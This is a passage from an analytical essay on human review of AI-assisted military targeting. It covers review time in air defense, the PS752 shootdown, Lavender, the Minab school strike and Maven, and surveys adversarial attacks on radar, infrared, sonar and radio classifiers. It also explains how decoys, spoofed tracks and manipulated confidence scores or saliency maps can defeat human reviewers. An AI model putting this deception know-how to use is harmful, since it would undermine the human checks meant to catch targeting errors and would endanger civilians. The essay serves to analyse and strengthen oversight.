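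Even 64% may be too low, because a good decoy would also make the reviewers who judge it correctly less sure, and Holbrook's results suggest that unsure people defer to the machine more often. If half of those reviewers deferred, reviewers would approve 80% of the decoys. The reviewers the decoy had already fooled would probably become more confident when the machine agreed with them. In Holbrook's experiments, people who kept their answer after the robot agreed raised their confidence by about 16 points out of 100, even though the robot agreed at random.

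## How much time does a reviewer have?

In the harder rounds of the aircraft experiments, participants had seven seconds to answer. Whether that resembles war depends on the kind of weapon. In air and missile defense, the speed of the incoming object limits the time for review, and extra staff can't extend it. In planned strikes, the target will often still be there tomorrow, and the time for review depends on how many targets commanders want to hit and how many people they assign to check them.

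### Counting the seconds in air defense

A crew defending a base has to launch early enough for its interceptor to meet an incoming missile at a safe distance. The time left for a person to think is

time for judgment = (D − K)/v − K/u − p

D is the distance at which the radar detects the missile, and K is the distance at which the interceptor has to meet it. v is the missile's speed, u is the interceptor's average speed, and p is the time the system needs to form a track, classify it and launch.

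Suppose the radar detects a cruise missile 25 kilometers away, flying at 250 meters per second, and the crew has to stop it when it is still 5 kilometers away. The missile reaches that point in 80 seconds. An interceptor averaging 500 meters per second needs 10 seconds to get there, and processing takes another 10, which leaves 60 seconds for judgment. The other rows change only the missile's speed and the detection distance. All the figures are invented.

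| Missile speed | Detected at | Time until it is 5 km away | Left for judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 m/s | 25 km | 80 s | 60 s |
| 250 m/s | 12 km | 28 s | 8 s |
| 750 m/s | 25 km | 27 s | 7 s |
| 750 m/s | 12 km | 9 s | None (11 s too late) |

Halving the detection distance cuts the review time by far more than half, because the interceptor's flight and the processing take as long as before. A crew that wants time for a second shot if the first misses also has to decide sooner. If it needs 5 seconds to see whether the first shot worked, the review time in the top row falls from 60 seconds to under 40.

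More time also gives a reviewer more evidence. An airliner climbing at 10 meters per second gains 600 meters in a minute, which a crew can see if it looks. In eight seconds it gains only 80 meters, which is easy to mistake for measurement error.

An opponent can shorten the time for review by using a faster missile, or by flying it low so that the curve of the earth hides it for longer. Spoofing can also shorten it, because a real missile has to cross the whole distance but a false track can first appear wherever the opponent puts it, including 12 kilometers out. Some crews would find its sudden appearance suspicious, but others would take it for a low-flying missile, which also appears late.

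### Flight PS752

On January 8, 2020, an Iranian air-defense unit shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight PS752 just after it took off from Tehran, killing all 176 people aboard. About four hours earlier Iran had fired ballistic missiles at bases in Iraq that housed US troops. It expected a counterattack and had moved mobile launchers close to the airport, but it left the airspace over Tehran open.

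The unit was an SA-15, a Russian-made vehicle that carries its own radars and missiles. According to *PS752 Accident Investigation* (Civil Aviation Organization of Iran, 2020), the crew moved the vehicle without realigning it to north afterward, so the display showed every object 107 degrees away from its true direction. (Iran's final report gives 105.) The airliner was coming from the airport, southeast of the unit, but seemed to be approaching from the southwest, the direction of Iraq.

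Iranian procedure required the operator to report a target to a Coordination Center and fire only on its order. Global Affairs Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (2021) gives the timeline from Iran's final report. The operator detected the aircraft at 6:13:56 a.m. and 23 seconds later sent the center a message that never arrived. After another 20 seconds without an answer, the operator fired. The missile exploded near the aircraft at 6:14:56, and the operator fired again 13 seconds later.

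The Canadian team, which had access to classified intelligence, found no reason to doubt the times Iran reported but could not confirm that the operator sent the message. It also criticized Iran for blaming a few junior people and leaving out the command above them.

Brigadier General Amir Ali Hajizadeh, who led the Revolutionary Guard's aerospace force, told reporters that the operator had "10 seconds to decide". Iran's own timeline gives 43 seconds between detection and launch, and the operator could have waited longer than that. The operator launched a second missile 30 seconds after the first, so the aircraft must still have seemed within reach. Waiting another half minute for an answer would probably have left the operator time for only one shot.

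Some evidence that the aircraft was not a cruise missile was available during those 43 seconds. Experts told the Canadian team that the misalignment should not have affected the speed or climb shown on the display, although the team did not know how precisely this model indicated altitude. Other checks were weaker because Russian IFF equipment may use a different radio band from airliners' transponders, and the vehicle's camera, if it worked, was operating in the dark.

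More seconds might not have saved the aircraft, since the crew of USS Vincennes had about seven minutes and still misread an airliner's climb. But on January 8 the Iranian command also had hours to find the fault. The Canadian team concluded that the SA-15 had probably been operating for six hours, during which nine other flights left the airport. If it was already misaligned, each flight would have appeared in the wrong place, and comparing one departure with the command's own picture would have exposed the problem. Iran says the misalignment began only when the vehicle moved 100 meters at 4:54 a.m., but four airliners took off after that too.

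No enemy caused any of this. The planned safeguard was sensible, since the Coordination Center could in principle use flight data that had not passed through the misaligned radar, but the operator gave up on the safeguard after 20 seconds.

### A thousand targets in a day

US forces used the Maven targeting system to strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours during the war with Iran that began on February 28, 2026, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran War Was Betrayed by AI* (2026). Summers (2026) calls the pace "inconceivable even just five years ago" in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*. The table shows the average time per target if reviewers did all their checking within those 24 hours. The last column uses 5,000 targets, Maven's reported daily capacity with large language models.

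| Reviewers on duty at any moment | 1,000 targets | 5,000 targets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 minutes | 17 seconds |
| 10 | 14 minutes | 3 minutes |
| 50 | 72 minutes | 14 minutes |

Keeping ten people on duty around the clock takes about thirty people working eight-hour shifts. If an analyst, a lawyer and a commander must each examine every target, those ten can spend only about five minutes on each examination.

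Staff can check fixed targets such as bases and bunkers weeks ahead, and the military has not published how many reviewers it had or when they worked, so a thousand strikes in a day do not prove that anyone rushed the reviews. The table shows that if the number of targets grows fivefold, reviewers have a fifth of the time for each, unless the military also adds reviewers.

### Twenty seconds in Gaza

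The best-known claim about hurried review comes from the journalist Yuval Abraham's 2024 article in +972 Magazine, based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. The article describes Lavender, a system that had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target before approving it, mostly to confirm that the person was a man. The officers knew that the system was wrong in about 10% of cases.

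If that account is right, the check could catch a woman whom Lavender had marked by mistake but not a wrongly marked man, so it could stop almost none of the errors that mattered. Just Security cites reports that operators often treated Lavender's recommendations as human decisions. The Lemkin Institute, which campaigns against genocide, argues that a "mere twenty-second assessment" is not meaningful control, because control includes considering how circumstances might change.

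The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. It described its systems as tools that help analysts cross-reference intelligence, and said its rules require analysts to examine each target independently. Kahn and colleagues also doubt the reports of reviews lasting only seconds. The accounts may describe different units or months, or one may describe the rules and the other what analysts did, but outsiders can't tell without a log of review times.

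The officer reported handling dozens of targets a day. Even 90 targets at 20 seconds each take only half an hour, so these figures suggest that the officer had time in a working day to spend several minutes on each. Unless other duties filled the rest of the day, the reviews were short because the organization expected no more of them, and hiring more reviewers would not have made them longer.

### The school in Minab

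On the first day of the Iran war, a missile hit a girls' elementary school in Minab. A letter from the Office of Senator Luján (2026) and other senators gives the death toll as 175 children and teachers, while a later Common Dreams report gives 156, including 120 children. According to Common Dreams, The New York Times reported that Pentagon investigators had preliminarily found that US forces were responsible and that the strike resulted from a targeting mistake. The mistake apparently came from the outdated record, which did not show the fence between the school and the neighboring base.

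A reviewer with a recent satellite image and a few minutes might well have noticed the fence, but an hour spent rereading the old entry would have achieved nothing. Whether a reviewer catches such an error depends on having enough time to check fresh evidence and being expected to do so.

The public still does not know whether the software proposed the school as a target, whether a person checked it, or how long that person had. Democratic lawmakers put the first two questions to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. In May, a member of Congress pressed Admiral Brad Cooper to acknowledge the mistake, and Cooper replied that the United States "does not deliberately target civilians". NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don't Know How AI Is Being Used* reports that the responsible committee's leaders knew little about the military's use of AI, though committee member Rob Wittman was confident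 that a human was in the loop.

Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters in June that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike. Palantir, which makes Maven, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Newsweek reports that officials have blamed old intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, but the Pentagon had not released its findings by November 26. That month, *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) was still proposing questions for lawmakers to ask about AI in targeting.

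Minab is therefore weak evidence about hurried review, and nobody has suggested that Iran caused the error. But the case does suggest a simple form of deception. An army that knows which of its buildings are on an enemy's target list can move its soldiers out and let the entry become outdated. It doesn't have to tamper with the enemy's software, and the building will look the same in old and new pictures.

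The strike formed the background to a hearing in Washington on September 16, 2026, before the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the US Congress. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that witnesses doubted whether human approval is enough to keep people in control. A reviewer can approve a target with one keystroke without authenticating it, which means establishing that the object matches its description in the record.

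The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* lists five witnesses, including Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, but none representing the Defense Department. Feldstein had earlier told a Council on Foreign Relations panel that "scale" made the Iran war unique. The witnesses' concern is reasonable, but only the military has the figures on staffing and review times needed to settle it.

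### What hurried reviewers drop, and how an opponent can hurry them

No experiment described so far isolates what people leave out when they check targets in a hurry. The shootdowns suggest an answer, but it is tentative because investigators study only the reviews that failed.

Reviewers who are short of time seem to first drop checks that depend on someone else or require waiting. The SA-15 operator stopped waiting for the Coordination Center, and the Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado did not wait to see whether the track would change. Reviewers then seem to drop comparisons that take some effort, such as reading an altitude twice to see whether it is rising. The Canadian team's experts thought the SA-15 operator might have fixated on targets in the assigned sector and neglected signs that one of them was an airliner. Reviewers keep reading the system's label for the target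 longest, because that takes almost no time.

Software can strengthen this tendency. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) argues that decision-support systems turn complicated, context-dependent assessments into numerical thresholds, which can steer commanders toward the machine's choice. For example, a hurried reviewer can compare a score of 87% with a threshold of 80% in a second.

This order is bad for catching deception. An opponent who has fooled the radar controls the track and the label, so the evidence most likely to expose the trick comes from another sensor or another person, and those checks take the longest.

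Sending many objects at once leaves the reviewer even less time for each. Suppose a reviewer has 60 seconds and needs 15 to check a track properly, which is enough time for four tracks. If twelve arrive together, the reviewer can spend 5 seconds on each, or check four properly and leave eight unchecked. The weapon then holds its fire against those eight, including any real missiles, if the reviewer is in the loop, but fires at all eight, including any false targets, if the reviewer is on the loop. An opponent who knows which arrangement the defender uses can choose the mix of real missiles and false targets accordingly.

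The people above the reviewer can also run out of time. If ten batteries each ask a headquarters about two tracks, and one officer needs 15 seconds for each query, the last answer arrives after five minutes. Iranian officials suggested that either the network or the staff was overloaded on the night Flight PS752 was shot down. Global Affairs Canada considered that plausible and found no evidence of jamming. Hajizadeh said the air-defense network also repeatedly reported incoming cruise missiles that night. If false alarms and ordinary air traffic were enough to overload the command, a deliberate raid with decoys would probably do so more easily.

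Decoys are less likely to rush the review of planned strikes, because staff can postpone it. But if decoys double the number of nominations and commanders still want the whole list reviewed each day, the same staff have half as much time for each one.

### When waiting also kills

Defenders of automated weapons reply that some attacks leave no time for a person to decide, so a crew that refuses to fire, or is still thinking, may die along with the people it protects. The bottom row of the first table is such a case. In a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), a coalition of religious groups asks for a human step before every lethal act but still allows exceptions such as missile defense, "where any delay is dangerous in and of itself".

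The reply is right about the fastest attacks, but how widely it applies depends on how many people would die from each kind of mistake. Suppose a crew detects an object that is either a missile, which firing would certainly stop, or an airliner with 176 people aboard. If the missile would kill 20 people, firing saves lives on average only when the crew is about 90% sure that the object is a missile. If it would kill 300 sailors, 37% is enough. A ship's crew can therefore be right to fire on evidence that would not justify firing from a battery near an airport.

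People also tend to underestimate how much time they have. Hajizadeh said there were 10 seconds to decide, but there were at least 43, and the crew that shot down the Tornado probably had time to wait too. A military that switches to automatic fire whenever a crew feels rushed will use it in cases where a person could still have helped.

An opponent can also exploit an exception for fast attacks by faking one. If a weapon fires without review at anything that looks like a missile and is less than 20 seconds away, no one will review a spoofed track that first appears 15 seconds away before the weapon fires at it.

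People can still decide beforehand what the weapon may attack. Summers points out that automated air defenses complete engagements without human intervention only "within a narrow envelope", using limits a person has set in advance. A commander can restrict automatic fire to objects faster than any airliner, or to a sector where no friendly aircraft fly. An opponent can still imitate a fast missile inside that sector, but a climbing airliner would no longer qualify as a target. The authorities could have closed the airspace over Tehran before they put the launchers on alert. They had planned the missile attack and expected a response, so they had hours to make that decision.

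## What can a reviewer check when the sensor is not a camera?

Extra time helps a reviewer only if there is something to examine. A video feed provides a picture, but many weapons depend on sensors whose output most people can't read. Software turns that output into something simpler, such as the symbol, track number and few figures on an air-defense operator's screen.

Other sensors give the reviewer more to look at, but the reviewer can't always understand it. Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) combines echoes collected along the path of an aircraft or satellite into an image of the ground. The image looks like a gray photograph, but its brightness shows how strongly things reflect radar. A thermal infrared camera shows temperature as shades of gray. Sonar may produce a picture of the seabed or a chart of the frequencies in a sound. A reviewer of an intercepted radio signal may get a direction,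 a frequency and the software's estimate of the transmitter type.

### One radar echo on its way to the screen

Bath's *Terrier/Tartar* (1981) describes SYS-1, an early automatic system that merged data from a US Navy warship's radars into a single picture. Modern systems do much more processing, but the basic steps are similar.

A radar examines about a million small volumes of air every second and could detect something in each. Filters first remove most echoes that lack the frequency shift that motion causes, because these usually come from land, sea or weather. The system then compares each remaining echo with the nearby background and keeps it if it stands out. A single detection is weak evidence, so the software usually waits for three or four that form a plausible path before it confirms a track. Classification software then labels the track, and the display shows it as an icon.

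| Step | What the system keeps | What the reviewer can no longer see |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering | Echoes from moving objects | Most echoes from the surroundings |
| Detection | A position and a signal strength | The shape of the echo, and anything too faint to count |
| Tracking | A smoothed path with a course and speed | Detections that did not fit, and flicker between sweeps |
| Classification | One label | Other labels that were nearly as likely |
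| Display | An icon and a few figures | How well the data supported them |

SYS-1's display also left out most of the jamming, which made it much easier to use but removed a sign that someone was interfering.

The Naval Air Warfare Center Weapons Division's *Electronic Warfare and Radar Systems Engineering Handbook* (1997) illustrates how processing can present a false target as real. In the chapter reproduced as RF Cafe's *General Radar Display Types*, a drawing of a raw display shows three real targets and a "ghost", a false echo that usually fades in and out and may come from birds or weather. An operator could identify all four. The processed display omits the weakest target and shows the ghost as real. The handbook adds that the computer might be right about the ghost, since it may have detected features of a real target that the operator could not see.

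### Why approving the icon adds no evidence

Suppose an opponent transmits a false echo and the system accepts it as a missile. The screen shows the same icon, and the same kind of course and speed, as it would for a real missile. The reviewer can judge only from the screen and from what they already know. If the two cases look identical and arise in the same circumstances, a reviewer who rejects 5% of real missile detections will also reject 5% of false ones.

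The catch rate then equals the false rejection rate, so the reviewer does no better than guessing (a d′ of zero), and being more skeptical won't help.

The icon is evidence of a missile, but it is only as reliable as the software that produced it. A person's agreement with it adds no independent evidence, but the engagement record will list two judgments, one by the machine and one by the person.

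A careful reviewer can sometimes do better than chance. The reviewer may know something that did not pass through the radar, such as the schedule of friendly flights. The display may also include a figure that contradicts the label, as the airliner's altitude did on USS Vincennes, so the screen looks different than it would for a real target.

How far back in the processing a reviewer has to look depends on where the deception entered. If an altered object exploits a weakness in the classifier, the underlying image may still be accurate, and someone who can read it may see the mistake. If the opponent transmits a false echo, the raw data contain it too, so the reviewer needs to find a flaw in the imitation or get evidence from another sensor.

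The operator who approved firing at the false Patriot track in 2003 did so "without independent scrutiny of the information available to him", according to a report quoted in Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*. More scrutiny might not have helped much if all that information came from radars affected by the same interference. Decision-support software can create a similar problem for analysts. Rosen and Anderson-Samways write that an opponent could spoof sensor data to make the software misidentify a target, and warn that its recommendations are hard to verify independently under time pressure.

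### Attacks on radar-image, infrared, sonar and radio classifiers

Researchers have deceived classifiers for all these sensors. They ran most of the tests on computers, and most of the attacks hid or disguised real objects rather than creating false targets.

In *SAIPAS* (2025), Lemeire, Law and colleagues simulated placing reflectors on and around military vehicles to make a classifier of synthetic aperture radar (SAR) images misidentify them. The attacker knew the classifier but not the radar's viewing angle. The classifier got an average of 69.1% of the altered images wrong, compared with 7.4% when the reflectors were arranged randomly, so extra bright spots alone do not explain the errors. *MAS-PD* (2025) reports similar average success rates, 68.82% and 67.14%, against two families of SAR image classifiers. According to Lemeire and colleagues, nobody has physically demonstrated this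 kind of attack on a SAR system.

It is unclear whether a person would notice such alterations. *SRAW-Attack* (2026) explains that changes to SAR images often have to be more visible than changes to photographs, because SAR images contain less information in which to hide them. That should help a human reviewer. Lemeire and colleagues point out that people find SAR images hard to interpret anyway, so an attacker has less need to be subtle. If both points are true, the attack might be obvious to a trained analyst but meaningless to an officer who rarely sees such images. *SRAW-Attack* also found that a classifier concentrated more on the background than on the vehicle. An analyst would presumably look at the vehicle, and so might make different mistakes from the classifier.

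Infrared attacks have worked in physical tests. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images*, tested clothing designed to hide its wearer from a detector. With volunteers standing three to seven meters from the camera, the attack succeeded in 80.11% of indoor images and 76.85% of outdoor ones. The rates were 7% and 8% for ordinary clothing, and 27% and 23% for clothing with a random pattern. The designed clothing was less effective against detectors it was not made for, succeeding 42% of the time against a newer model from the same family. It also quickly became less effective beyond eight meters, and most military sensors work at much longer distances.

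Hu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Thermal Topology Collapse*, achieved 92.59% in physical tests at distances of up to 8.4 meters. In digital tests, their averages across nine detectors ranged from 53% to 78%, depending on the set of images. The two teams' results are not directly comparable because Zhu and colleagues counted a person as found only if the detector was at least 70% confident, while Hu and colleagues required only 50%. *Unleashing the Representational Power of Fourier Shapes for Attacking Infrared Object Detection* (2026) also criticizes studies in this area for using inconsistent tests.

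Both attacks hide people, so the results say little about how often a reviewer would approve a false target.

A sonar experiment in *Lambertian-based Adversarial Attacks on Deep-Learning-based Underwater Side-Scan Sonar Image Classification* came closer to producing false targets. It attacked a classifier that sorted sonar images into three categories. A one-step version of the attack cut the classifier's accuracy to 7.31%, and a repeated version cut it to zero. Attacks meant to produce a particular wrong label succeeded 97% of the time. The test was digital, but an opponent who could do the same at sea might get harmless objects labeled as mines. *Adversarial Perturbations of Physical Signals* (2024) used an example from underwater acoustics to show that an attacker could fool a classifier by altering the physical signal, without access to the computer.

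False targets at sea can also arise without an opponent. *Machine Learning for the Internet of Underwater Things* (2026) describes how bubbles in ships' wakes create false targets and how sharp changes in water temperature bend sound, which shifts an object's apparent position. An opponent can add recorded sounds to these effects. A sonar operator who notices something odd will therefore often have an innocent explanation for it.

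When the sensor intercepts radio signals, the attacker may be the sender. *Dual-Domain Constraints* (2025) describes a transmitter that slightly alters its own signal so that an eavesdropper's software misidentifies the modulation (the way the signal carries information). *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification* (2025) covers attacks on software that recognizes individual transmitters. A reviewer who sees only the software's label cannot detect either kind of deception.

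No published study seems to have had trained image analysts judge the same deceptive radar, infrared or sonar inputs as the software. Two infrared studies offer hints. Zhu and colleagues labeled all 6,000 of their test images by hand, so people could evidently find the wearers that the detector missed, but the labelers knew that someone was there. Hu and colleagues asked 20 volunteers to rate how inconspicuous several patterns looked, and their own pattern scored 3.60 out of 5. The study does not describe the volunteers as analysts, and the ratings did not test whether they could find the person.

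### What trained people can read in the raw data

Some people read images from these sensors for a living. Matzen, Haass and colleagues, in *Effects of Professional Visual Search Experience on Domain-General and Domain-Specific Visual Cognition*, tested eight professional SAR analysts, eight people who worked with SAR images but were not analysts (mostly radar engineers), and eight novices. Each person had up to 45 seconds to look at each of 20 scenes, half of which contained a target. A second image beside each scene showed what had changed between radar passes.

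| Group | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts | 74.4% | 9.5 seconds |
| Experienced non-analysts | 70.0% | 14.5 seconds |
| Novices | 56.9% | 22.4 seconds |

If each group missed targets about as often as it saw targets that weren't there, the analysts' d′ was about 1.3 and the novices' was about 0.35. Training clearly helps, at least compared with none. The analysts and the engineers differed in accuracy by only 7 answers out of 160, which could be chance, but the analysts were significantly faster. Even so, the analysts got a quarter of the scenes wrong when nobody was trying to deceive them. A person without this training could add very little, even with full access to the raw image.

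*Human in the loop for autonomous underwater threat recognition* (2019) studied mine hunting with sonar images from real exercises off Belgium. It divided the images between expert operators and software according to how difficult the seabed was, and the results supported keeping the operator in the process. The study shows that people can do useful work with raw sonar data, but it did not test them against deception.

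Radar operators can easily lose their skill at interpreting raw video once software does the tracking. According to Bath, an operator working from raw video builds a mental map of the area, learns what clutter and jamming to expect in each part of it, and adjusts their decisions accordingly. An operator who checks the raw signal only when an icon looks suspicious will not have built that map.

But the military had good reasons to automate the work. Engineers compared warships' manual tracking in 1967 and 1970 with recordings of the radar signals and found that crews had missed targets that were detectable in principle. An operator could usually follow no more than six targets at once, and heavy jamming could fill the display with so much information that real targets were lost. Trunk likewise writes in *Automatic Detection, Tracking, and Sensor Integration* that operators can be very accurate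 but are "easily saturated" and tire quickly. These are reasons not to have people search the whole sky, but they apply less to a reviewer who examines the raw signal behind one nominated track.

Physics gives that reviewer something definite to test. A radar can measure an object's speed from its changing position, and also from the change in frequency of the echo, the Doppler shift:

Doppler shift = 2 × closing speed × radar frequency ÷ speed of light

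A missile approaching a 3-gigahertz radar at 250 meters per second should produce a Doppler shift of about 5,000 hertz. If the track closes at that speed but the shift is only 1,000 hertz, something is wrong. A capable opponent may fake a matching speed and shift, so a match does not prove that the missile is real.

A second look can also help. In the SAR simulation, the attack failed at some viewing angles, and it would be less effective if the vehicle moved. If the classifier's errors at two angles were unrelated, the attack would succeed at both 48% of the time (0.691 squared). The real figure is probably higher, especially for similar angles, but a label that changes between passes is a good reason to call an analyst. A check against a different radar is harder to defeat, because a jammer has to transmit on both radars' frequencies at once.

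These checks require the system to keep the raw data and let the reviewer open it quickly. This is feasible for at least some weapons, since the Navy handbook mentions modern radars that have a raw display alongside the processed one. The reviewer also needs regular practice with ordinary data from the same sensor, because a false signal stands out only to someone who knows what a real one looks like. The analysts' average of 9.5 seconds per scene would fit easily into strike planning, but not into the fastest air-defense engagements.

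### One false ship position

Ships broadcast their identity, position, course and speed by radio through the Automatic Identification System (AIS), and the standard messages carry no proof that they are genuine. Suppose an opponent transmits a false AIS message that places a warship 40 kilometers from a coastal missile battery. Software matches the ship's identity to a target list and nominates it as a target. The reviewer sees an icon, a name, a course and a speed of 20 knots.

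A reviewer who has only the display can reject an impossible movement, such as a ship that travels 10 kilometers in a minute. If the opponent has faked a realistic route, the reviewer can tell only that someone sent a believable message.

A reviewer can check a ship's reported position against the times at which two receivers picked up the message. Radio waves travel 300 meters in a microsecond. If the reported position is equally far from both receivers, the message should reach them at the same moment. If it reaches one of them 40 microseconds early, the transmitter is 12 kilometers closer to that receiver than to the other, and the position is false. This check works only if the receivers' clocks are synchronized and the system saved the arrival times. Even then, the reviewer could not tell a hostile transmitter from a real ship whose satellite navigation had failed or been spoofed.

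The battery's radar could show whether anything is there, but not necessarily at this range. From 20 meters above the water, a radar can normally see a 10-meter-high ship only out to about 31 kilometers, so the lack of an echo at 40 kilometers would not show that the area was empty. An echo would show that there was an object in about the right place, but it could be a fishing boat that the opponent had picked for the purpose. Identifying the ship would take a picture or a report from someone nearby, and it would have to be recent, because a ship moving at 20 knots covers 37 kilometers in an hour.

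A false aircraft position is easier to check with radar, because the same radar has a line of sight to an airliner at 10,000 meters from more than 400 kilometers away. If a sufficiently powerful radar has a clear view and detects nothing there, the reviewer has good grounds to refuse. If it detects an aircraft, the reviewer still has to work out whose it is, and an aircraft flying at 250 meters per second moves 15 kilometers in a minute.

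## Do confidence scores and visual explanations warn the reviewer?

An icon on a display doesn't show how well the data supported its label. Designers can provide some of that information by displaying a confidence score or highlighting the parts of an image that most affected the label. Both cues come from the same software that chose the label, so an input altered to cause a wrong label can distort them too.

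### Where a score of 95% comes from

A typical image classifier first gives a raw score to each category it knows. It then converts the raw scores into shares that add up to 100%, using a function called softmax:

share for a category = e^(its raw score) ÷ the sum of e^(raw score) over all categories

If the only categories are "tank", with a raw score of 5, and "truck", with 2, the share for "tank" is 148 ÷ (148 + 7), or about 95%. The display shows this share as the confidence score. This classifier cannot output "neither", so a haystack that got the same raw scores would also appear as a tank with 95% confidence.

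A classifier is calibrated if its confidence scores match how often its labels are right. Engineers test this on images whose true labels they know. If the classifier gives 1,000 ordinary images scores of about 95%, about 950 of the labels should be right.

That figure describes a group of images, and it carries over to a new image only if the new image comes from a similar group. Suppose an opponent adds 200 successful deceptions that also score 95%. None of their labels are right, so the group now has 950 right labels out of 1,200, or 79%. In general,

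share of labels that are right = 0.95 × (1 − q)

where q is the share of deceptions among the images with that score. If half of them are deceptions, fewer than half of the labels are right, but the display still shows 95%. Engineers can't find q by testing on ordinary images, and the opponent can change it from one day to the next.

Confidence scores can also mislead when no opponent is interfering. ARI warns that a targeting model trained in one environment will produce confident wrong outputs in another, such as a model trained on overhead images of Houston and then used in Russia or Germany. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) measured how medical software trained on chest X-rays from one American hospital performed at others. With the same threshold, one model detected 42% of edema cases (fluid in the lungs)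 at the first hospital and under 1% at Stanford. It still ranked the Stanford cases fairly well, but nearly all of them scored below the threshold.

### Scores under attack

Software sometimes reports low confidence when an image has been altered, but it can also become more confident. *Uncertainty Quantification In Surface Landmines and UXO Classification Using MC Dropout* (2025) found that a classifier for landmines and unexploded munitions became much more uncertain on images altered to change the label it assigned. In *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP*, Lu, Tao and colleagues (2025) found that alterations often lowered the uncertainty of CLIP, a widely used model that matches pictures to descriptions, while also making it less accurate.

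The attacks on the landmine classifier were designed only to change the label, but an opponent can also manipulate the score. Galil and El-Yaniv (2021), in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, altered photographs so that a classifier kept every label but gave its wrong labels higher scores than its right ones. Its accuracy stayed at about 78%. In the strongest version of the attack, where the attacker knew the model completely, almost all of the top-scoring fifth of labels were wrong. In one example, a pair of binoculars that the classifier had mistaken for a tank received a higher score than a real tank.

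This attack requires knowing the correct labels, which Galil and El-Yaniv consider a weakness for large-scale use. That would matter less in war, since an army knows which of its own tanks are real. But the experiment altered image files, not physical objects.

An opponent may also want to lower a score. *The Confidence Trap* (2026) distinguishes attacks that raise the score of an unchanged label from attacks that lower it. If analysts see only nominations that score above 80%, lowering a real launcher's score from 90% to 70% removes it from their list.

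Making a model harder to fool doesn't necessarily make its confidence scores trustworthy. In *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026) compared many methods of training classifiers to resist altered images. Several improved accuracy under attack but made the scores worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. A reviewer would then face fewer errors, but the scores would be less useful for finding them.

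Better calibration is not a reliable defense either. *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested language models that output confidence estimates with their answers. One calibration method made the models much less overconfident on ordinary questions but more vulnerable to attack. This could matter for decision-support systems such as Maven, which now include language models.

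### Maps of what affected the label

A saliency map is a heat map laid over an image to show which parts most affected the classifier's output. If the map for a "tank" label highlights a patch of empty field, the reviewer has a reason to doubt the label. Saliency maps help in this way only if they reflect how the classifier reached its answer and if wrong answers produce maps that look wrong.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested the first condition by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers, which destroys what the network has learned. A faithful map should then change completely. The maps from one popular method, Guided Backpropagation, barely changed, and they resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines and has learned nothing about the objects. Two other methods, plain gradients and Grad-CAM, passed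 the test. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) later found that the results depend on the task, and that Guided Backpropagation passes on some specially designed images. A method that fails the original test may therefore still be useful for some tasks, but a map that convincingly outlines a tank isn't necessarily faithful.

Opponents can also alter the maps. In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) produced pairs of images that looked the same to people and got the same label but had very different maps. In *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) could choose what the altered map showed. One map displayed the words "this explanation was manipulated", while the classifier's output barely changed.

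Those experiments are several years old, and none of them measured how well an unaltered map exposes an ordinary mistake. Chapagai and colleagues tested this with two models, each of which made 303,768 decisions about X-rays from the United States and Vietnam. Between 47% and 66% of the models' reported findings were wrong. The team measured how strongly each map concentrated on the chest, then calculated how often a correct finding would score higher than a wrong one, which would be 50% of the time if the measure were useless.

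At the hospital that supplied the training images, the maps scored 48% for one model and 52% for the other, compared with 65% and 66% for the models' own confidence. The maps did best in Vietnam, at 62% for one model, but confidence still did better there, at 69%. Adding the maps to an error detector based on confidence never improved it by more than about one percentage point. The Grad-CAM maps passed the randomization test for both models, so unfaithfulness in Adebayo's sense does not explain these results.

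Chapagai and colleagues explain the result partly by how the maps work. In one of their two models, the values in the full map add up to the label's raw score, apart from a constant. The map therefore shows how that score is spread over the image and does not independently check it. A confident mistake comes from strong apparent evidence, which in an X-ray usually lies in the chest, as it does for a correct finding.

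The same reasoning suggests that maps would do little to expose a good decoy. The map for an inflatable tank would probably highlight the turret and gun, as it would for a real one. A patterned object like the turtle might produce a stranger map, unless the opponent had altered the map too. Maps may be more useful to engineers than to reviewers, because many maps together can reveal that a model habitually relies on the background. However, the X-ray study had no adversary and no human readers, and it reduced each map to one number, so a person might notice something that the number left out.

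### What the cues do to people

Experiments mostly find that explanations make people accept more of a system's advice, whether it is right or wrong. Even an imperfect cue could help if it instead made reviewers more careful when the system is likely to be wrong.

The clearest recent test is *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), which asked 240 people with experience of buying or evaluating used cars to judge whether 16 asking prices were reasonable. Each person got advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. Some also saw a written explanation, and some saw separate verdicts, one based on the photographs and one on the car's specifications.

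| What participants saw | Accepted right advice | Rejected wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 69.9% | 40.0% |
| Explanation | 74.6% | 37.7% |
| Overall verdict only | 69.8% | 41.9% |
| Separate verdicts as well | 74.7% | 35.8% |

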